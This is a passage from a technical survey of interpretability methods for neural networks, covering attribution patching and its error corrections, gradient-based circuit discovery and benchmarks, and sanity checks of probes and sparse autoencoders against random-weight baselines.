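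### Estimating every patch at once

Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of one activation a, with the prompt and all earlier activations fixed. Patching changes a to a + δ, so its true effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

A first-order Taylor expansion around a gives M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ, and therefore

Δ ≈ δ·∇M(a).

Nanda named this estimate attribution patching. Two forward passes, one per prompt, give δ for every activation, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Each estimate then takes only a multiplication and a sum. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each of them at each of 100 tokens takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, which makes it roughly 30,000 times faster.

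The formula is almost the same as gradient times input, except that it multiplies the gradient by the difference between two runs. It therefore has the same problem with flat regions. Suppose M(a) = ReLU(a − 1) and the patch changes a from 3 to 0.

| Method | Gradient used | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real patching | None | −2 |
| Gradient at 3 | 1 | −3 |
| Gradient at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average gradient between 3 and 0 | 2/3 | −2 |

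The gradient at 3 overestimates the effect because the output stops falling once a drops below 1. The gradient at 0 misses the effect completely, and a researcher patching in the opposite direction, from 0 to 3, would use that gradient. The average gradient gives the exact effect because it amounts to integrated gradients for a single internal value, with the other run's value as the baseline, and integrated gradients satisfies completeness.

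### Saturated attention, cancelling effects and large patches

Kramár and colleagues studied errors in attribution patching in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They focused on important components that receive low scores. A component that scores too high does little harm, because researchers can patch the top candidates directly and discard it.

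One cause is saturated attention. An attention head computes how much to copy from each token by comparing a query vector with each token's key vector and applying a softmax to the resulting scores. With two tokens, the weight on either token depends only on the difference between their scores. If that difference is 6, the weight is 0.998 and the softmax is nearly flat. A patch that changes the difference to −6 lowers the weight by 0.995, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.03. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after them. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together.

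A neuron's direct and indirect effects can also nearly cancel. A neuron may raise the output directly by 1.0 and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To avoid such underestimates, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.0, which keeps the average well above zero. This requires one backward pass per layer.

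In Pythia-12B, blocking layers in this way corrected the scores of three important neurons that had ranked far too low. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as the explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause, perhaps indirect effects that cancelled each other.

Kramár and colleagues called the method with both repairs AtP*. It found the most important components with fewer forward passes than the alternatives they tried, but it still ranked a small minority of them far too low. Without the repairs, the method ranked many important components far too low, especially keys and queries. Both versions did only somewhat worse on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts.

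Large patches are also a problem, because a linear estimate is most accurate for small changes. Nanda found that attribution patching worked well for individual heads but badly for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer. The model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so replacing the whole stream is a large change, while replacing one head's contribution is usually a small one. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP layer mainly represents which token is present. Tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect the model to behave linearly between two of them.

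### Measuring the error

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared attribution patching with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about John and Mary. They also tested relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. The version they used keeps the ordinary gradient for linear layers. It treats the rescaling factors as constants, along with the part of each activation function that sets how much of the signal passes.

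The table gives the correlation with real patching for a selection of their models. The first number in each cell is for attribution patching and the second is for relevance patching.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
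| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates are unrelated to the true effects. One badly estimated layer can lower a correlation considerably, and the researchers' figures show a clear mismatch at the first MLP layer. Relevance patching does much better on these outputs, but its correlations for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, are only moderate.

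Common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation failed the weight randomization test because they mostly pass back positive contributions. Relevance patching uses rules that keep both positive and negative contributions, so the earlier result does not apply to it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked for the source of the error. The next term of the Taylor expansion is

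½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the patched activation. For example, if M(a) = a² and the patch changes a from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The gradient predicts 4, and the extra term supplies the other 4. One more backward pass is enough to compute it.

These second derivatives depend on the whole network after the patch. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750 percent, which was worse than making no correction. They consider earlier repairs such as AtP* incomplete for the same reason.

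For large patches, they split the change into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. "Names" refers to prompts like the one about John and Mary, and "facts" to prompts that test factual knowledge.

| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
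| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

On Pythia-410M, the single step overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual prompts, even five steps left errors of about half the range, so the numbers are too inaccurate to report as effects. The correction would also fail in the ReLU example, where the second derivative is zero at both 3 and 0. The theory assumes a smooth function, so it suits most transformers, which use smooth activation functions.

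On smaller models, integrating the gradient separately for each head was about as accurate as the five-step correction. But Zhang and Wang estimate that this per-head integration would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model with eight billion parameters.

They also treat an estimate as unreliable if the extra term is large relative to it. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which had underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. This check flagged the head, and the correction moved it up to 12th. At the recommended threshold on Pythia-410M, the check caught 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

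### From scores to circuits

Researchers often use these scores to find a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce a certain behaviour. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used attribution patching to score edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, and kept those with the highest absolute scores. On three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand, this generally recovered the circuit better than ACDC, an automated method that relies on real patching.

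The estimates themselves were poor. On a task of completing Python documentation, they explained only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects and were on average about twice the true size. A rough ranking can therefore be enough to recover a circuit, at least when the result is judged against a circuit that people found by hand. Syed and colleagues point out that such circuits are also imperfect.

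Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, preferred to test whether the circuit does the model's work. They run the model on the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. If b is the full model's result on the clean prompt, b′ its result on the corrupted one and m the circuit's result, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m − b′) / (b − b′).

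A score of 1 means that the circuit behaves like the full model, and 0 means that it has lost the behaviour.

By this test, edge attribution patching sometimes failed badly. For prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", which GPT-2 Small should continue with a plural verb, the method's circuits of 100 and 200 edges had no connected path from input to output. Unlike the other methods, it gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, although the behaviour depends on that edge.

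Hanna and colleagues improved the scores with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the two prompts in five proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. Its circuits were at least as faithful as the original method's on all six tasks. On the names task, though, they reached a faithfulness of only about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching exceeded 0.8.

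Averaging gradients is not exact in EAP-IG as it was in the ReLU example, because blending the prompts changes all the activations together. Suppose M = ab, with a and b both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a alone lowers the output by 1, which the ordinary gradient predicts exactly. Along the blended path, b averages 1/2, so EAP-IG predicts a drop of only 1/2. This may help explain why Hanna and colleagues did not find consistently smaller errors with EAP-IG, although its scores correlated better with real patching on every task.

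Blending also makes it possible to use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. Without a patch, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every component. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that researchers typically judge circuits by the same divergence, so using it for the scores optimises directly for the test. This is an advantage in the benchmark, but it makes the result weaker evidence. Blurred baselines similarly did well when the deletion test also blurred the pixels.

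### The 2025 benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare such methods on the same models, prompts and measures. They compute the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and measure the area between the resulting curve and 1, so a perfect method would score 0. The table shows some of the results.

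| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
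| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average. The simpler method did better on the two Llama tasks shown here, so averaging gradients is not always an improvement. Information flow routes, which rely on vector similarity instead of measuring or estimating the effect of a change, did much worse on most tasks.

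Real patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it, which may account for part of this. Real patching also tests each edge alone, whereas a circuit requires replacing thousands of edges together, and their joint effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Estimating each patch accurately therefore doesn't guarantee a good circuit. The researchers also trained a model to contain a known circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, real patching scored 0.28 at picking out that circuit's edges, and EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81.

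### Gradients between learned features

Heads and neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, and people can often say what such a feature responds to. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features as the parts of a circuit. Because there were so many features, they estimated the features' effects with gradients, including integrated gradients.

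Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated part of this work on Pythia-70M, using prompts that test subject-verb agreement. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while accounting for half took about 1,500 neurons. But when they removed the part of the residual stream that the autoencoders failed to reproduce, the model's performance collapsed, so the features alone do not explain the behaviour.

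Marks and colleagues also used feature circuits to repair a classifier. A person looked through the features in its circuit and switched off those they judged irrelevant to the task, which made the classifier generalise better. Researchers have used pixel maps to look for shortcuts too, but with feature circuits a person can remove the suspected feature from the model and measure the result.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025) goes further by simplifying the model before attributing anything. The researchers replace the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, trained to approximate their outputs using interpretable features. For each prompt, they draw an attribution graph showing how strongly the active features affect one another and the output. They demonstrate the method on an 18-layer model, and Willison notes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that a companion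 paper used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

As rakaar explains in *Paper of the Day*, the researchers freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values for the prompt, which makes the interactions between features linear. A gradient gives exact effects in a linear system, so saturation no longer causes errors. It is still uncertain whether the replacement model works the way the original model does, and a graph with frozen attention cannot show why a head attended to a particular token. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* therefore lets users change a feature's value and observe the effect on the model's output.

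Researchers also still use the simpler edge scores. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) used EAP-IG to look for the circuit behind exaggerated statements of confidence, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) used it to decide where to edit a model's knowledge. Both papers describe the basic score as the activation times its gradient. Apart from the sign, this product estimates the effect of replacing the activation with zero, whereas Nanda's formula estimates the effect of replacing it with its value from the other prompt.

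### What is different from a pixel map?

Attribution patching estimates the result of a specific experiment. In the ReLU example, an estimate of −3 is wrong because the patch changes the output by −2. A plain gradient map would show a slope of 1, which is correct but does not predict what happens when *a* falls to 0.

The other prompt also supplies the baseline. For a photograph, someone has to decide whether black, grey or a blurred copy represents the absence of an object. In patching, the replacement is an activation that the model computed for a real prompt, and that prompt is chosen to isolate one difference. The combination can still be unnatural, since one activation comes from one prompt and the rest from the other.

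The gradient does not have to be reliable on its own, because researchers can measure the true effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) warns that the basic score is small wherever the gradient is close to zero, however much the activation matters. Researchers can patch the highest-scoring components to check them, but they also need to know whether any important components scored low. Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any component they overlooked.

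Gradient maps can also be tested against experiments in image models. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of photographs and measured how well their maps predicted the results.

### The prompts and the measure define the question

A patching experiment can only find what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts about John and Mary call for a name, so the experiment can't show how GPT-2 Small predicts that a name should come next. If the corrupted prompt contained a random third name instead, the experiment would test how the model distinguishes the right name from an unfamiliar one.

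The choice of output measure also matters. If the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, a patch that merely destroys the model's preference brings the difference to 0 and so appears to restore half of the clean behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little agreement among researchers on which measures and corruptions to use. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also warn about pitfalls in choosing a measure.

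Even the direction of the patch can reverse the conclusion. Suppose two components, A and B, are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows how the output changes when a researcher patches only A.

| How the output depends on A and B | Clean value into corrupted run | Corrupted value into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if either is 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | −1 |

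A is sufficient but not necessary in the first row, and necessary but not sufficient in the second. Real models contain redundancy like that in the first row. When researchers disable one of the heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name to the output, other heads partly take over, so the measured effect understates what the disabled head normally does.

A correct measurement also doesn't establish what the model is computing. Nanda's experiment shows that information about the repeated name moves to the last token in layers 7 and 8. The model could mark the name as a duplicate and send that mark forward, or it could send the name itself and then rule it out as an answer. Both would give the same patching result, so researchers had to study the individual heads to establish that GPT-2 Small detects the duplicate first.

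## Do newer interpretability tools pass the same kind of test?

Researchers now apply the idea behind the weight randomization test to tools that examine a network's internal activations. They run the same analysis on a network with random weights and compare the results. As with saliency maps, similar results don't necessarily mean the tool has failed, because a random network still passes on information about its input. Researchers therefore need to establish what each tool should find in a random network before they can count a similar result against the tool.

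### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy does not prove that the network has learned about parts of speech, because the probe may have learned the task from its own labelled training examples.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed using a control task to measure this. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, matching the number of part-of-speech tags, and kept that label the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

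They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018, and an untrained network of the same kind that received ELMo's word vectors as input.

| Activations | Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
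| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned random labels almost as well as real tags, so its accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo.

The untrained network came within 0.3 points of ELMo's second layer. The small gap makes sense because many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, and the word is still easy to identify from a random network's output. Random labels were harder to predict from ELMo's second layer than from the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang inferred that the probe on the second layer relied less on the word's identity and more on what ELMo had learned from context.

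*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels in a control task. Its method reached 74.48 percent accuracy on one such task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. If the activations identify the word, they contain most of what a probe needs for the control task, so high control accuracy does not come entirely from the probe.

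Control tasks remain in use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

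### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations from a few learned features. Researchers often judge it by how well another language model can describe what activates each feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores depend on the model being studied having learned anything.

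They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each:

- the model's original weights from before training;
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.

As a control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

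For 100 features from each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description based on passages that activated the feature. It then used the description to predict whether marked tokens in passages activated the feature. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The random models' scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's. In the sample features Heap and colleagues published from layers 0 to 12 of the largest model, eight from the trained model scored between 0.80 and 0.99, eight from the random model with trained embeddings between 0.62 and 0.95, and eight from the control between 0.46 and 0.57. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations of trained and random models with broadly similar accuracy.

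One explanation is that random layers preserve structure in the text. Suppose that an activation vector x is a mixture of a few active features z, each with its own direction in the matrix D:

x = Dz + noise.

Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

The same few features are active, and only their directions have changed. A word such as "record" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, and a random network turns that embedding into another fairly consistent pattern that an autoencoder can find. The control removes this consistency, which leaves little to describe. Heap and colleagues also found that random layers can make activations look sparser even when the input is pure noise, but they leave open which effect matters more.

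A random transformer should therefore produce features for individual words, but there is no reason to expect abstract ones. To check this, the researchers measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. This entropy is close to zero when a feature responds to only one token. The table shows some of their examples.

| Model | What activates the feature | Layer | Entropy | Description score |
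|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | The word "black" | 4 | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| Trained | Parts of surnames, such as Dunham and Jolie | 20 | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Random, trained embeddings | The word "record" | 16 | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Random, trained embeddings | The letters "scar", as in "Oscar" | 4 | 0.347 | 0.620 |
| Control | No clear pattern | 8 | 0.580 | 0.532 |

Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random models, where features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and were also easy to describe. Averaging all the description scores hides this difference.

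Commenters in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, made much the same point. A random model can get a high score with trivial features, because a feature that responds to one word is the easiest kind to describe. One commenter quoted a check that Anthropic published in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic found many single-word features but could make little sense of the others.

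In an early version of their paper, Heap and colleagues inferred that sparse autoencoders may offer only limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the later version, they conclude more cautiously that high average scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned computations. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion, since the entropy measure does separate trained from random models.

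### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder gives each feature a direction used to rebuild the model's activation. They fixed one or the other at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction change during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

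The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. The causal editing test swaps feature values between two inputs, for example to change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan without changing the language it gives. The two columns are for different autoencoder designs.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
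| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match fully trained autoencoders and that standard tests cannot confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. But for rebuilding activations and causal editing, only the mild version comes close, and it is less random than it sounds because training can still change its directions a great deal within the limit. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that starting point, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

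The probing results are stronger evidence. The single best feature for predicting a concept such as sentiment had an accuracy of 0.70 in both the fully trained autoencoder and the one with random directions. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

Their experiment on artificial data also shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations well without finding the features that produced them. They generated activations from 3,200 known, equally common features and trained four types of autoencoder on those activations. Three types explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of them found only 3. The fourth type recovered 99.9 percent of the features, but only 43 percent when some features were much rarer than others, as in real models.

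Having more features that affect the output does not show that an autoencoder is better. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) estimated these effects with attribution patching and counted 328 important features for a trained autoencoder. With a random encoder, the count rose to 3,040 because nearly every feature was active and passed its signal through the trained directions.

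Some benchmarks are unreliable for other reasons too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of tests and advised against using two of them. The others gave noisier results than researchers had assumed.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests of noise will produce about 50 false positives.

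*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation a "dead salmon" when a method produces it for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. In its simplest example, a BERT model with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for multiple tests, many components of the activations appeared to correlate with whether a review was positive. A correction should remove most of these correlations, but it doesn't help when a probe really can predict sentiment from a random network.

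For such cases, the paper proposes a test against many random networks. Let T be the score of an explanation, such as a probe's accuracy. Researchers apply the same method to B random networks and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

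The paper ran this test on three kinds of probe, each time with 100 random networks:

- For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. The probes used averages over all the words in a text, and such an average probably reveals which words occurred even if the weights are random.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random networks.
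- For the latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M's embeddings already explained about 45 percent of the variation. Random layers on top reduced this to about 38 percent, while the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, because the test measures what training added beyond what the input and the architecture supply. The result therefore depends on what the researchers randomize. In the geography experiment, they kept the trained embeddings to find out what the later layers contributed.

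A poor choice of comparison can make the test too easy. *PhysSAE* (2026) looks for physical concepts in networks that solve equations. Shuffling a concept's values across positions destroyed their smoothness, so every concept passed the test. The study therefore used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as comparisons, since these also compute smooth functions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and treats every explanation as a statistical estimate. It recommends that researchers state which questions about the model an explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure errors. It also recommends reporting the uncertainty and any rival explanations that fit equally well. The paper exempts exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them.

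### Circuits and causal tests

Researchers often find circuits with gradients, and a natural test is to compare a circuit with random sets of connections of the same size in the same trained model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits did better than 100 such sets. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy on the task to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44 percent in the other six. This is good evidence that the circuits matter for the task, though it doesn't show that each is the only correct explanation.

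Whether real circuits appear more stable than random ones depends on the size of the random circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often a conclusion about a circuit changed between equally defensible analyses. Across all sizes, conclusions changed in 73 percent of comparisons for real circuits and 68 percent for random ones, so the real circuits looked less stable. But random circuits with more than 1,000 connections touched every component of the model and always led to the same conclusion, which lowered the random circuits' average. Among circuits of equal size, conclusions changed in 27 percent of comparisons for real circuits and 42 percent for random ones. The real circuits were therefore more stable, though their conclusions still depended partly on the choice of analysis.

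Causal tests can distinguish a trained model from a random one if they measure a skill the trained model has learned. Changing an activation usually changes a random network's output too, but it can't restore an ability to choose between "John" and "Mary" that the network never had. Another common test replaces activations with the autoencoder's version and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Heap and colleagues note that this test is meaningful only for the trained model, because a random one predicts badly either way.

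Even causal tests can fail if the method is too flexible. Interchange interventions patch part of a network's activations and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They require a map between the activations and the algorithm's variables. With nonlinear maps, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reached over 80 percent accuracy on randomly initialized models. A flexible map can perform the computation itself, much as a large probe can. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this, but assumes that the network represents information linearly.

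Several explanations can also pass the same causal test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which units A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A gives the correct output for every input when B is set to 0, and a circuit with only B does the same when A is set to 0. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the circuit with only B, which predicts 0 while the full model outputs 1. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units. In a large model, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

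Baselines other than random weights are also useful. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* gave a predictor model access to three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, and compared its predictions with those it made from only a transcript of the studied model's behaviour. None of the tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone.
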